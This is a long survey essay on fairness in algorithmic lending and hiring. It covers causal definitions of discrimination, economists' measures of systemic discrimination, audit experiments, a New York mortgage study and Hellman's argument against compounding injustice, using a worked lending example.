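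An employer can avoid some of this by changing the conditions that make the prediction true. A model trained on past employees predicts how people will do under the conditions those employees worked in, and the employer sets many of those conditions. It could pay for travel or arrange shifts around the bus timetable, then see whether people who live far away still leave the job sooner. Barocas and Selbst made the general point that training, family-friendly hours and a more welcoming workplace can change who succeeds in a job.

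## 2017 to 2026: Measuring how much of a disparity passes through earlier injustice

An employer that ignores commuting distance, or a lender that ignores income, gives up some accuracy to reduce a disparity. Whether this is worth doing depends partly on how much of the disparity comes from an earlier wrong, which a correlation between race and income can't show. Since 2017 computer scientists and economists have tried to measure that share with explicit models of cause and effect.

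### A diagram of the lending example

A causal diagram joins variables with arrows, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. In the worked example, employers pay group B 20% less than group A for the same work, and the lender approves anyone earning at least $45,000. Its diagram is

group → income → loan decision

with a second arrow into income from skill. Income is a mediator because it lies on the path between group and decision.

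The diagram has no arrow straight from group to decision, because the lender never looks at group, and none from group to skill, because the two groups have the same skills. Someone who thinks that bad schools held group B back might draw a different diagram of the same data, with an arrow from group to skill.

With a diagram, one can ask what would have happened to a particular person if their group had been different. For example, suppose a woman in group B does work worth $50,000 but earns $40,000. If her group were A and her skill were the same, following the arrows shows that she would earn $50,000 and the lender would approve her.

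### Counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), the computer scientists Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva turned this thought experiment into a test. A prediction passes if the person would have received the same one as a member of another group, holding fixed everything about her that group membership does not influence. In symbols,

P(Ŷₐ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_b = y | X = x, A = a)

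for every prediction y and every other group b. Here A is her actual group, X is what the lender knows about her, and Ŷ_b is the prediction she would have received in group b.

The simplest way to pass is to use only variables that race has not affected, even indirectly. For an American lender, that rules out income, credit history and probably address. A model may still use the part of an affected variable that race did not influence, if that part can be worked out from the diagram. Kusner and colleagues demonstrated this by estimating law students' underlying knowledge from test scores and college grades, after allowing for race and sex, and using the estimates to predict first-year marks. The predictions were somewhat less accurate than those of a model that used all the variables.

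In the lending example the underlying quality is skill, and the lender can recover it exactly by dividing group B's incomes by 0.8. It then approves the 300 people in group B whom it had refused because of the pay gap. Its score gives them a 95% chance of repaying, so it forecasts 15 defaults, which would be right if employers had paid them fairly. But they still earn $40,000, and 60 of them will default.

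A second difficulty is that correcting incomes by group is direct discrimination under American law. The lender removes the overall effect of group on the decision only by adding a direct effect that cancels the effect through income.

### Permitted paths

Niki Kilbertus and five co-authors took a less demanding approach in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). The analyst marks a variable as "resolving" if they accept race's influence on it as non-discriminatory. A path from race to the decision is acceptable if it passes through a resolving variable. The lender passes this test if the analyst marks income as resolving and fails it otherwise.

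Men who applied to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s were 14% more likely to get in than women, partly because women had applied to different departments. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) draw one path directly from gender to admission and another through the choice of department. They suggest that the second path might be acceptable, since society may have given women the wrong incentives without the university having discriminated. Calling that path acceptable excuses the university because somebody else caused the difference, and the argument about compounding is a challenge to that excuse.

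Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim divide a disparity into three parts. The direct part is the protected trait's direct effect on the decision, and the indirect part is its effect through mediators. The spurious part comes from variables that differ between the groups although the trait did not cause the difference.

Suppose group B is also younger than group A, for reasons unrelated to how anyone has treated the group. As a result, 100 of its members who would otherwise hold $60,000 jobs are in starter jobs paying $40,000. The lender now approves 400 people in group B instead of 500, and the gap grows from 30 to 40 percentage points. Of those 40 points, 30 are indirect, 10 are spurious and none are direct.

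It can be hard to decide which variables belong in the spurious part. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard diagram gives ZIP code as an example of a variable that the protected trait does not influence. But in a city where landlords and lenders kept Black families out of some districts, race did influence where people live. Putting ZIP code in the spurious part would therefore leave some effects of segregation out of the measured effect of race.

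Plečko and Bareinboim's *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* treats business necessity as a list of permitted paths. Along each permitted path, the protected trait must affect the prediction exactly as much as it affects the real outcome, and along every other path it must have no effect on the prediction. If no path is permitted, the average prediction must be the same for every group. If every path is permitted, the predictions must be calibrated, subject to technical conditions. These two standards are incompatible whenever the groups' real outcomes differ, and the paper presents them as the two ends of a range.

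In the lending example, group A's average chance of repayment is 92% and group B's is 87.5%. If income is a permitted path, the gap between the groups' average scores should be exactly 4.5 points, as it is. If income is not permitted, the gap should be zero, and the lender again forecasts 15 defaults where 60 will occur. The rule applies to the score, not to how the lender uses it. The $45,000 cut-off turns a 4.5-point difference in expected repayment into a 30-point difference in approvals.

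Closing a path reduces accuracy. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), also by Plečko and Bareinboim, works out the loss in a simple model with two groups of equal size. Suppose race lowers income by β, income varies within each group with a standard deviation of σ, and each extra dollar of income raises the amount repaid by γ. If race affects repayment only through income, ignoring income raises the average squared error by

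γ²β²/2 + γ²σ².

The first term comes from the pay gap and the second from differences in income among people of the same race. With a pay gap of $10,000 and a standard deviation of $15,000, the second term makes up 82% of the loss. A lender that ignores income therefore loses mostly information unrelated to race.

### The economists' definitions

Economists have traditionally explained discrimination by prejudice or by beliefs about groups, as Onuchic (2023) describes in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*. Neither explanation fits a lender that ignores race. Onuchic defines discrimination as treating ostensibly equal people differently, and adds that one often has to specify in what way they are equal.

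Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, start from that specification, which they call the reference qualification and use as a baseline. Total discrimination is the difference in average decisions between members of two groups who have the same baseline. Direct discrimination is the difference in decisions between people who look the same to the decision-maker apart from their group. Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that would remain if the decision-maker applied one rule to both groups. It arises because discrimination by people elsewhere changed what the decision-maker sees.

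The lender's direct discrimination is zero whatever the baseline. The total depends on whom the analyst compares.

| People who count as equal | Group A approved | Group B approved | Total | Direct | Systemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same income at application | same rate | same rate | 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| Would repay the loan | 760 of 920 | 475 of 875 | 28 points | 0 | 28 |
| Same skill | 800 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 30 points | 0 | 30 |

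In a 2024 version of their paper, the economists write that most economic studies of discrimination implicitly use the baseline in the top row. They liken the middle row's baseline, true outcomes, to the legal idea of disparate impact.

The choice of which patients to compare can even reverse the direction of the measured bias. In an invented example, three economists study whether doctors recommend cancer screening fairly, and each gets a correct result for a different comparison. The first compares patients whose files are identical and finds a small bias against White patients. The second compares patients who told the nurse the same things and finds a small bias against Black patients, because nurses had used more serious language in White patients' files and the doctors only partly allowed for it. The third compares patients with the same actual cancer status and finds a large bias against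 Black patients, who know less about their relatives' illnesses because their families saw doctors less often.

Even with a fixed baseline, there may be more than one way to split a gap between direct and systemic discrimination. Suppose a harsher lender requires an income of $45,000 from group A and $50,000 from group B. It approves 800 people in group A and 200 in group B, a gap of 60 points. Under group A's rule it would have approved 500 people in group B, so 30 points are direct and 30 are systemic. But if group B's rule is applied to group A's incomes, all 800 would still get a loan, so none of the gap is direct and all 60 points are systemic. Bohren and colleagues suggest averaging the two results, which gives 15 direct points and 45 systemic points.

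They also distinguish two ways in which other people's discrimination can reach a decision. It may distort the evidence about someone, as when a referee describes a good worker badly, or change what the person can do, as when an employer denies her training. Hellman's distinction between false and true records is very similar. The lender's case is the second kind, since low pay makes repayment harder.

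### Experiments with employers

Audit studies with matched applications vary only the applicant's name, so they miss any effect of earlier discrimination on the rest of the application. Bohren and colleagues therefore developed the iterated audit, which also measures how one decision affects the next.

In one experiment, researchers sent fictitious applications to car companies. Among applicants without work experience, 25.6% of those with typically White names got a call back, compared with 13.2% of those with typically Black names. With one line of experience, the rates were 31% and 27%. An ordinary audit of experienced applicants would have found a gap of only 4 points.

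But the Black applicants would have had more trouble getting the experience. In a survey, 107 hiring managers estimated that 55% of call-backs to inexperienced applicants lead to a job offer. If applications succeed or fail independently, one application gives a White beginner about a 14% chance of a job and a Black beginner about 7%. Eight applications, the median number of local openings, raise their chances to about 70% and 45%. After fifty applications, nearly everyone in both groups would have a job. Earlier discrimination therefore matters most when the number of openings is moderate. With eight openings, it accounted for nearly half of the total discrimination in the second round of hiring. The estimate depends on managers' answers about how often they make offers, and the researchers did not follow real careers.

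In a second experiment, the economists had a language model write letters of recommendation from identical CVs with male or female names. The model described men and women differently, much as human referees do in earlier studies. The economists then asked 296 hiring managers to rate candidates.

| Candidate | Name | Letter written for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Male | A man |
| B | Female | A man, with the name and pronouns changed |
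| C | Female | A woman |

Managers rated A and B about the same. They rated C lower than A by 28.6% of a standard deviation on the chance of being hired and by 31.4% on expected pay. The difference between B and C was about as large, so almost all of the disparity came through the letters. Measures of how much the letters stressed ability or leadership explained almost none of the disparity, which suggests that an employer could not easily find and delete the harmful words. Because software wrote the letters, the experiment is better evidence of how managers react to such differences in letters than of how often real referees create them.

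The version published in 2025 includes both field experiments. An earlier experiment, with 208 hiring managers according to Imas (2023), *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit*, tested whether knowing about past discrimination helps. The managers rated CVs for entry-level jobs. The researchers gave some Black applicants less experience, to reproduce the effect of discrimination found in a 2003 study, and the managers knew this. They still rated those applicants about 0.2 standard deviations below White applicants with the experience typical of White workers, and nearly all of the gap was due to the difference in experience.

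The result is relevant to what a lender could do with similar knowledge. A manager who knows that bias kept someone out of a job may still want an employee who has done the job before, and to that extent the low rating is not a mistake. But the researchers thought managers tend to read a poor record as a sign of poor ability even when they know it has another cause. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Participants were paid for accurate predictions about workers, yet they corrected for little or none of the bias in evidence they knew was biased against a randomly chosen group.

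### Effects that reinforce each other

These experiments follow discrimination through only two decisions. In *What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"* (2024), McMillon, an economist at Emory University, calls the economists' definition of systemic discrimination precise but much narrower than those of other social sciences. McMillon also asks why the effects of an injustice last at all. In McMillon's model, they shrink by a constant proportion each period unless something amplifies them.

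Suppose the gap in pay starts at 20 points and halves every generation. Half of each generation's pay gap adds to the next generation's gap in credit, which also halves. The credit gap is 10 points in the first generation, 10 in the second, 7.5 in the third and 5 in the fourth. McMillon proved that such a spillover cannot on its own make an inequity permanent. But if the credit gap also feeds back into pay at the same rate, for instance because families without mortgages can't move near better jobs, both gaps settle permanently at 10 points.

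McMillon concludes from this that where pay strongly affects access to credit, raising underpaid workers' wages also improves their access to loans. Changing how lenders treat income weakens the link between pay and credit but leaves the pay gap in place. McMillon also cites an estimate that the racial wealth gap would take more than 200 years to close even if Black and White Americans could build wealth on equal terms from now on.

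### Mortgage refusals in New York

Estimates from real loan records are less certain than those from experiments, because researchers cannot randomise applicants' finances. In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (March 2026) tried to divide the racial gap in mortgage refusals using federal records of 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022. Of these, 6,744 came from Black applicants. Lenders refused 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the White ones.

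Duraimurugan Rajamanickam treated four financial variables as mediators: the applicant's income, credit score, debt payments relative to income, and loan size relative to the home's value. Rajamanickam then estimated how often lenders would have refused Black applicants if their finances had followed the same pattern as those of White applicants in similar neighbourhoods.

| Part of the refusal gap | Percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
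|---|---|---|
| Through the four financial variables | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Total after adjustment | 7.9 | not given |

Debt relative to income accounted for 2.4 points of the indirect part, credit score for 1.6, income for 1.4 and loan size for 0.7. Rajamanickam concludes that about 77% of the gap comes from structural inequality and that the other 23% is a lower bound on direct discrimination.

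Neither conclusion is secure. The federal records do not include credit scores, so the study inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from lenders' stated reasons for refused ones. If a lender gave credit history as its reason for refusing an applicant, the study therefore assigned her a low score, which then helped to "explain" the refusal.

The direct part may also include differences that lenders saw but the records left out, such as savings or time in a job. By the study's calculation, such a factor could account for the whole direct effect if it were linked to both race and refusal by a risk ratio of 1.68, which isn't very large. The study's method is meant to work even if something unrecorded, such as inherited wealth, affects both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. But the proof assumes that the refusal rate among people with a certain level of debt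 is the rate that would result from giving anyone that level of debt. That is not true if people with high debts also differ in unrecorded ways.

The study also treats the neighbourhood's income and racial make-up as background rather than as something race affected. Black applicants were looking at neighbourhoods where on average 57.7% of residents belonged to minorities, compared with 27.2% for White applicants. Rajamanickam acknowledges that treating these variables as mediators would increase the indirect share. Even a perfect estimate of that share would show only how much of the gap passes through applicants' finances. The records don't show why those finances differ, so they cannot separate, for example, a discriminatory pay cut from a difference in age. The 6.1 points are therefore best read as describing where the gap appears.

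Bohren and colleagues report that Zivin and Singer used the economists' method to study how home values vary with pollution for different racial groups, and attributed 75% of the disparity to systemic discrimination working through other neighbourhood amenities. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (Cross and Buccola, 2024) divides the systemic part further, into channels such as education, income and household formation. It puts the variables in the order they occur and credits each one with its effects on later ones. This works if the order is clear, but an important cause missing from the data can distort the result.

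### Whether race can be a cause

All of these methods treat race as a cause. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected to this in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), which is mainly about sex but also applies to race. A causal diagram assumes that any arrow can change while the others stay the same. An arrow from race to income therefore implies that race is a trait a person would have regardless of her income, schooling or treatment by the police.

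Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these conditions are part of what race is, just as moving diagonally is part of being a bishop in chess rather than an effect of being one. They hold that a group's position in society makes it the kind of group it is, and is also why discrimination against it is a special kind of wrong. If they are right, the instruction to change a woman's race and keep everything that race did not affect has no clear meaning, because little may be separate from race. A model that splits a gap into "race" and "income" would also miss part of what it is meant to measure.

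The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replied in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022) that many experiments on discrimination change a signal of race rather than anyone's race. When researchers change the name on a job application to a car company, they learn how employers respond to the name, which is an ordinary causal result that doesn't depend on what race is.

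This answer works well for direct discrimination. It can also cover some earlier wrongs, because each employer who underpaid a worker was also responding to signals, and an iterated audit links a series of such responses. It doesn't help much with a family's lack of inherited wealth or a childhood in a segregated district, since neither resulted from one person's decision after reading a name.

The argument about compounding may be able to avoid the dispute by starting the diagram from the earlier wrong instead of from race. In the lending example, the 300 extra refusals happen because employers cut group B's pay by 20%. We can ask what would have happened without the cut, without having to imagine a person of a different race. McMillon's model takes this approach by tracing the later effects of discriminatory acts and leaving the reader to decide which acts were unjust. But the approach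 requires a list of wrongs, which the New York mortgage records don't contain.

### Choosing the baseline

The U.S. Supreme Court has chosen baselines without using the word. It compared workers who could do the job equally well in *Griggs*, and applicants with the same test result in *Washington v. Davis*. Better statistics would not have settled which comparison was right.

The lender can argue for using income at application as the baseline because it should answer only for its own decisions. The 300 refused applicants can reply that they are as skilled as the people it approved, and that only an earlier injustice separates them. Someone who accepts the reply still has to decide how far back to go. In the version of the example in which 100 more members of group B are in starter jobs, they might be there because the state gave them bad schools, not because they are young. The lender's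 records would be the same either way, with 800 approvals in one group and 400 in the other. If bad schools are the cause, systemic discrimination is 30 points measured from skill and 40 points measured from birth.

Even an analyst who knew every cause would have to choose between those two figures by deciding whether a lender should take account of bad schools as well as unfair pay, which is a moral question. Listing income as a permitted path is also a moral decision, because it means the lender need not consider why an applicant's income is low.

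## 2018 to 2024: The duty not to compound injustice

Hellman holds that a lender must consider whether an applicant's income is low because somebody wronged her. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), published as a book chapter in 2018, she took the idea from Judge Wisdom's opinion in *Local 189*, the paper mill case, and extended it to people who had no part in the earlier wrong. She then extended the argument to laws that treat men and women differently, in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* (2020), and to accurate data, in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, drafted in 2020 and published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024.

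### Reform, compensation and everyday dealings

When a woman applies for a loan after her employer has underpaid her because of her race, the lender may have several duties connected with that wrong. Like everyone else, it should support fairer institutions, such as effective laws against pay discrimination. If it had underpaid her itself, or profited from the underpayment, it might owe her compensation. Hellman argues that even if the lender has made reasonable efforts to meet these duties, the applicant's history should still affect how it treats her.

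This duty applies even to companies that did nothing wrong and gained nothing. But it arises only when a company has a decision to make about a victim, and it requires only that the company not make things worse. A lender that approves the loan has met the duty, even though its customer still earns too little and nobody has repaid her lost wages.

### When an action compounds an injustice

An action compounds an injustice only if it worsens or prolongs the harm of the earlier wrong and the actor takes that wrong, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting. Hellman chose the word "compound" because it covers both requirements. The verb means to make something bad worse, and the noun means a mixture, here of the actor's conduct and the wrongdoer's.

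In Hellman's clearest case, Amy is a victim of domestic abuse. She is more likely than other women to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge her more, as some American insurers did until most states restricted the practice. The higher premium adds a financial loss to her injuries, and the insurer charges it because of the abuse.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, recounts an example from the 2018 chapter that shows why the actor's reason matters. Thieves rob a shop, and while its owner is struggling to recover, an entrepreneur opens a competing shop down the street. The new shop makes the effects of the robbery worse whatever his reason for opening it there. But he compounds the injustice if he chose the street because the robbery had weakened his competitor, and not if he chose it because it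 has plenty of customers.

Most employers and lenders neither know nor care whether an applicant has suffered an injustice. If the principle covered only decisions based on victimhood itself, as in Amy's case, it would seldom apply. Hellman therefore considers Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers want because officials unjustly underfunded her school. An employer rejects her for lacking those skills, as it would anyone else who lacked them. Hellman says that this employer also compounds an injustice, because it chooses its criteria and how much each one counts in a society where some applicants had bad schools. It is less responsible than the state for Aliyah's difficulties, but it bears some responsibility for deepening them.

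Darnell, the loan applicant in the case described earlier, earns less than he should because employers have discriminated against him as a Black man. His lender stops using salary and looks instead at credit history, health and marital status. Hellman doubts that education, occupation or rent payments would be much less affected by discrimination, since it may have influenced where he studied, what work he does and whether he can always pay the rent.

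| Case | Earlier wrong | Added harm | Reason for the decision | Compounds the injustice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy's insurer | Abuse | Higher premium | The abuse | Yes |
| Aliyah's employer | Underfunded school | No job | Poor skills, an effect of the schooling | Yes |
| Darnell's lender | Job discrimination | No loan | Low pay, or its effects on his credit, health and marriage prospects | Yes |
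| New shop on a busy street | Robbery | Lost customers | Demand in the street | No |
| New shop beside a weakened rival | Robbery | Lost customers | The rival's difficulties, an effect of the robbery | Yes |

Hellman calls the definition rough, and Darnell's case shows one place where it is unclear. Bad schooling left Aliyah without skills, which is a single step. Darnell's case has more steps, because discrimination lowered his pay, low pay made him less likely to marry, and the lender then marks him down for being single. Hellman still describes this as a direct effect. If effects that distant count, the principle seems to also protect someone whose parents could not get a mortgage because employers had underpaid them. Almost every item in a credit file might then be an effect of injustice for somebody.

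The requirement that the decision add to the harm excludes some victims of the earlier injustice. In the worked example, the lender refused 500 people in group B, 200 of whom would have missed the cut-off even on fair pay. On a strict reading, the lender compounds the injustice only for the other 300. Hellman also speaks of "entrenching" an injustice, which might include the 200, because without a loan they may find it harder to recover from years of low pay.

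### Weighing the reason

Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice counts against an action, so other reasons may outweigh it. In one of her examples, an abusive partner's violence probably comes from abuse he suffered himself. Leaving him adds to the harm of that abuse, but nobody has to stay with a dangerous partner for that reason. His history might still be a reason to give him time to find help.

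Charles's case is closer. He suffered abuse as a child and is prone to violent outbursts. The state is considering him for parole, and the data show that victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend. If the state counts the abuse against him, he stays in prison longer because somebody hurt him when he was a boy. Hellman thinks this is a strong reason not to count it, but she accepts that the people he might injure matter too and does not say the state must release him.

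She thinks the reason is decisive in Amy's case. The insurer could charge all its customers slightly more, though because insurers compete, a law may have to bind all of them.

Hellman concedes that for employers and lenders the principle may make a difference only "at the margins", to applicants who fall just short. The lender in the worked example breaks even if 10 borrowers in 11 repay. It would lose an average of $100 by lending to an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying, and $1,200 by lending to each of the 300 people in group B whom the pay gap pushed below the line. Hellman does not explain how to put a dollar value on the moral reason. It could plausibly outweigh a $100 loss, but is less likely to outweigh a $1,200 loss. Lending to all 300 would take $360,000 of the $585,000 that the lender makes on its other borrowers.

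Another 200 people, in group A, earn $40,000. They are just as likely to repay, and a refusal harms them just as much, so any reason to be generous to people on low incomes applies to them equally. Under the principle, the lender has a further reason that applies only to the 300. The lender cannot act on that reason alone without looking at applicants' race, which would be direct discrimination. If it lowered the cut-off to $40,000 for everyone, it would lose $600,000 on the 500 new loans and make an overall loss of $15,000.

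The lender could avoid this conflict by using the rent check described earlier, which let it approve 310 more people in group B at a profit. Even a weak moral reason is enough to require a change that costs the company nothing. So the principle may do more to make companies search for alternatives than to make them accept losses.

Hellman gives two reasons why the principle matters even if it changes few decisions. It would explain the common view that employers and admissions officers should prefer a slightly less qualified applicant from a historically disadvantaged group. She also thinks that recognising the reason not to compound injustice has moral significance even when other reasons outweigh it, though she doesn't explain what that significance is. An employer that took this seriously might still turn Aliyah down but offer her training, or tell her which course to take before applying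 again.

### Direct and indirect cases

A lender can use sex to predict who will repay. If sex predicts repayment because employers pay women less for comparable work, the lender compounds that injustice. Hellman calls this the direct case. In the indirect case, the lender uses income instead of sex, but women's incomes are lower because of injustice. Hellman argues that this lender compounds the injustice too.

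Direct discrimination can do far more damage. Suppose the lender in the worked example knew each applicant's group but nobody's income. Group A's average chance of repayment is 92% and group B's is 87.5%, so the lender would make $120 on the average loan to group A and lose $375 on the average loan to group B. It would approve everyone in group A and no one in group B, whereas the income rule approves 500 people in group B. With fair pay, both groups would average 92%, so group membership predicts repayment only because employers paid group B unfairly.

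American law almost always forbids direct discrimination and often allows indirect discrimination. Hellman explains the difference by drawing on her earlier argument that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Classifying people by race or sex often demeans them, while a neutral rule is much less likely to. The law therefore has two reasons to forbid direct discrimination, that it demeans people and that it compounds injustice, but usually only the second reason to forbid indirect discrimination. She thinks this makes some sense of a more lenient rule for indirect discrimination, but says that a thorough commitment to not compounding injustice would favour the stronger bans in other countries.

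Hellman expects the indirect case to become more common as companies base more decisions on more data, though she admits this is speculation. She recommends instructing prediction software to look for variables that predict well but produce less disparity. If accuracy then falls a lot, she takes this as a sign that the data reflect a great deal of earlier injustice. That inference is hasty, because accuracy would also fall if the groups differed for innocent reasons, such as a difference in age.

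### The fit with disparate impact law

Hellman's principle has much the same structure as disparate impact law, since both allow a good enough reason to justify the harm. On her account, the business necessity defence removes rules that compound an injustice without a good enough reason. Eidelson applies this to a test on which White candidates score higher than Black candidates. Some Black candidates who fail would have failed even without the injustice, but the more closely race and scores are correlated, the more likely it is that injustice explains any one Black candidate's low score.

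Hellman's principle explains only part of indirect discrimination law. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court recognised a disparate impact claim against a minimum height for prison guards. Women are shorter than men on average, but not because anyone wronged them, so the height rule did not compound an injustice. Hellman accepts that some indirect discrimination is like this. Other reasons have to explain that part of the law.

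Eidelson distinguishes a weaker kind of rule, under which a company need only show that its practice best serves its ordinary goals, from a stronger kind, under which the benefit must be large enough to justify the harm. Hellman's principle supports the stronger kind because it requires weighing the harm against the benefit, and the European requirement of proportionate means leaves room for that weighing. A court that upholds an income rule simply because income predicts repayment has not considered whether the extra profit justifies the harm to applicants whose employers underpaid them.

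### Why sex predicts what it predicts

Hellman's account of sex classifications begins with a puzzle in American constitutional law. A government needs a strong justification for treating men and women differently, but it is hard to say what separates the differences in treatment that courts allow from those they forbid. One approach is to ask how closely sex tracks the trait the government cares about. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. Police had arrested 0.18% of young women and 2% of young men for drink-driving, and the Court found the connection between sex and drink-driving too loose to justify the law.

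Hellman thinks courts should ask why the connection exists. In *Reed v. Reed* (1971), the Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of estates. At that time men probably did have more financial training on average. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon had pointed out that in a more sexist society, where women got even less education, sex would have predicted financial skill even better. If courts tested only for accuracy, the law would then be easier to defend because women had suffered more. Hellman's explanation avoids this result because it considers why women lacked the training. Others had kept them from it, and the law used that lack as a reason to deny them more experience.

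She reads *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973) the same way. The armed forces automatically paid servicemen an allowance for their wives, but servicewomen had to prove that their husbands depended on them. Wives were much more likely than husbands to be dependent, largely because employers and social expectations had kept women out of work. Hellman admits that the Court did not give this reason. It objected that the government relied on administrative convenience without proving that the rule saved money.

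She draws a two-part test from these cases. A sex classification is presumptively unconstitutional if earlier sex-based injustice plausibly explains why sex predicts the trait, and if using sex would make that injustice worse. The men-only admissions policy of the Virginia Military Institute, a state college, which the Court struck down in 1996, fails both parts. Few women wanted to attend, partly because they had grown up hearing that the military was for men, and the policy shut out the women who did want to. Lower fitness standards for women in military or police training probably pass, because injustice is a less likely explanation for the average difference in strength, and the lower standards let more women in. Biology matters in this account only as evidence that injustice is not the cause of a difference between the sexes.

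The test also permits some classifications that help to undo an injustice, because they do not compound it. Hellman says she is not defending them as compensation.

*Feeney*, the ruling that upheld Massachusetts' preference for veterans, is the obvious counterexample to Hellman's account. Hellman replies that a ban on using sex still prevents a good deal of compounding. A state employer cannot observe how many hours an applicant will work in future, so it might guess from her sex if the law allowed it. Hellman also replies that *Feeney* conflicts with the best explanation of the Court's own cases, which is a reason to change the rule. Her account therefore describes the law on direct discrimination fairly well, but it is a proposal for reforming the law on indirect discrimination.

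The duty is harder to apply to a question the Supreme Court declined to hear in 2017. Wisconsin judges had used COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The program compared men only with other men and women only with other women. Women commit far fewer crimes, so a woman who is risky for a woman can get a high score even if she is a low risk compared with offenders in general. Hellman thinks this practice is more likely to compound injustice than using sex as an ordinary variable, which would usually lower women's scores. But she isn't sure that injustice explains why men are more violent. The evidence on testosterone conflicts, and she doubts that every difference in how parents and schools raise boys and girls is unjust. If injustice doesn't explain the difference in violence, then scoring the sexes separately doesn't compound an injustice behind it.

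### Misfortune

Hellman asks whether the principle should also cover misfortune, meaning harm that does not result from a wrong done to the person who suffers it. In one example, Brett grew up in a family where crime was common, and his father and older brother are in prison. He comes up for parole for a crime he committed at 18, and the data suggest that people from such families reoffend more often. If it seems unfair to hold his family against him, there may be a reason not to compound misfortune either. Hellman does not reject that view, but she limits her claim to injustice because she is more confident about that case.

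This is a reasonable start, but it leaves unclear what makes Amy's case troubling. Another woman might have the same risk of dying as Amy because of an inherited heart condition. If the insurer has an equally strong reason to spare this woman the higher premium, the abuse adds nothing to the argument, and the principle is a general reason not to burden people for things beyond their control, with no special connection to race or sex. If the insurer's reason is weaker in her case, Hellman has to explain why a third person's wrongdoing makes it stronger in Amy's. Hellman's idea of a mixture partly explains this. By using the abuse, the insurer becomes involved in extending what the abuser did, while nobody caused the other woman's heart condition.

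The evidence Hellman cites for the moral intuition does not settle this. In a 2019 study, the sociologist Barbara Kiviat examined how policymakers judged the use of credit scores to price car insurance. As Hellman reports, they approved of it if they thought carelessness explained why the scores predict claims, and objected if they thought poverty did. This shows that people care why a prediction works, as Hellman says. But poverty can come from illness or a closed factory as well as from injustice, and Kiviat herself mentions bad luck alongside the inequities of history in her conclusion.

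One practical advantage of including misfortune is that a lender would no longer need to find out whether an applicant's low pay came from discrimination or bad luck.

### Knowing the cause

A lender rarely knows why an applicant earns little, but Hellman replies that people always have to act on the best evidence they have. If a lender has good reason to think that injustice explains why women earn less, it has a reason not to use income against them, and that reason gets stronger as the explanation becomes more likely. Lawmakers may want more certainty than a single company needs. She finds the explanation well supported, because employers discriminate, women get steered into lower-paid fields, and fields that attract many women pay less. She also says she is claiming that injustice causes the correlation between sex and income, not that being female causes low pay, so she can avoid the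 dispute over whether race or sex can be a cause at all.

The worked example shows how a lender might apply this without recording race. Of 500 applicants on $40,000, 300 earn that amount because of the pay gap, so if the lender refuses one of the 500, there is a 60% chance that it is compounding an injustice. For an applicant on $32,000, the chance is zero on the strict reading. Employers underpaid everyone in this group, but the lender would have refused them even at fair pay. This result is uncomfortable because the poorest victims get the least protection.

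A real lender doesn't know the 60% figure and can't get it from mortgage records or studies of the earnings gap. This matters more when the fairer rule is less profitable. A lender choosing between two equally profitable rules only needs to know that injustice explains some of the disparity, and there is ample evidence of that. But if the fairer rule would cost $360,000, the lender needs a much better estimate, and Hellman's argument doesn't provide a way to find one.

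Injustice can also explain a correlation without having harmed a particular person. Some women have never lost pay or training because of their sex. If a lender gives one of them a lower score for being a woman, it does not compound any earlier injustice to her, yet the law protects her too. Hellman raises this problem, and one of the two answers she suggests is that if injustice caused the correlation, every woman is at risk of having suffered it. That would justify a lender in acting cautiously when it cannot tell who the victims are, but it does not show that the lender has wronged a woman who was not a victim.

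The other answer, which Hellman credits to Eidelson, treats the duty as part of a wider duty to ensure that society is fairly structured. This covers women who have suffered no injustice, because using sex against any woman helps keep the unfair pattern in place. But it brings the duty close to the duty to build fairer institutions, which Hellman had set aside at the start. An underpaid applicant also could no longer object simply that the lender had made her own injury worse. Hellman left the choice between the two answers to later work.

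## 2021 to 2026: Objections to the duty and rival accounts

One of the two answers Hellman left open makes the duty not to compound injustice part of a wider duty to keep society fairly structured. She credits that idea to Eidelson, a law professor at Harvard, but in 2021 he went further and concluded that there is no separate duty. He thinks the wider concern, together with two other familiar ones, accounts for everything that troubles people about cases like Amy's and Darnell's.

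Suppose Darnell, the loan applicant whose employers underpaid him because he is Black, is one of the 300 people in group B who do work worth $50,000 but earn $40,000. The lender refuses him because his income is below $45,000. His employers clearly wronged him. Eidelson and the philosophers who have joined the debate disagree about whether the lender wrongs him too, and what it should do with his application.

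### The harm of a visible pattern

Eidelson argues that if two countries have the same spread of incomes, but only one has a poor population that is mostly Black, that country has an extra problem. Employers there learn that skin colour predicts training, and use skin colour to choose between applicants. Black workers then have less reason to train, because employers won't notice, and the prediction keeps coming true. People also live and make friends largely within their own group, so when one person loses a job, the neighbours lose an employed contact. Finally, people who already think badly of a group tend to meet its troubles with blame instead of help. Eidelson contrasts the American reaction to crack cocaine in Black communities with the reaction to opioids in White ones.

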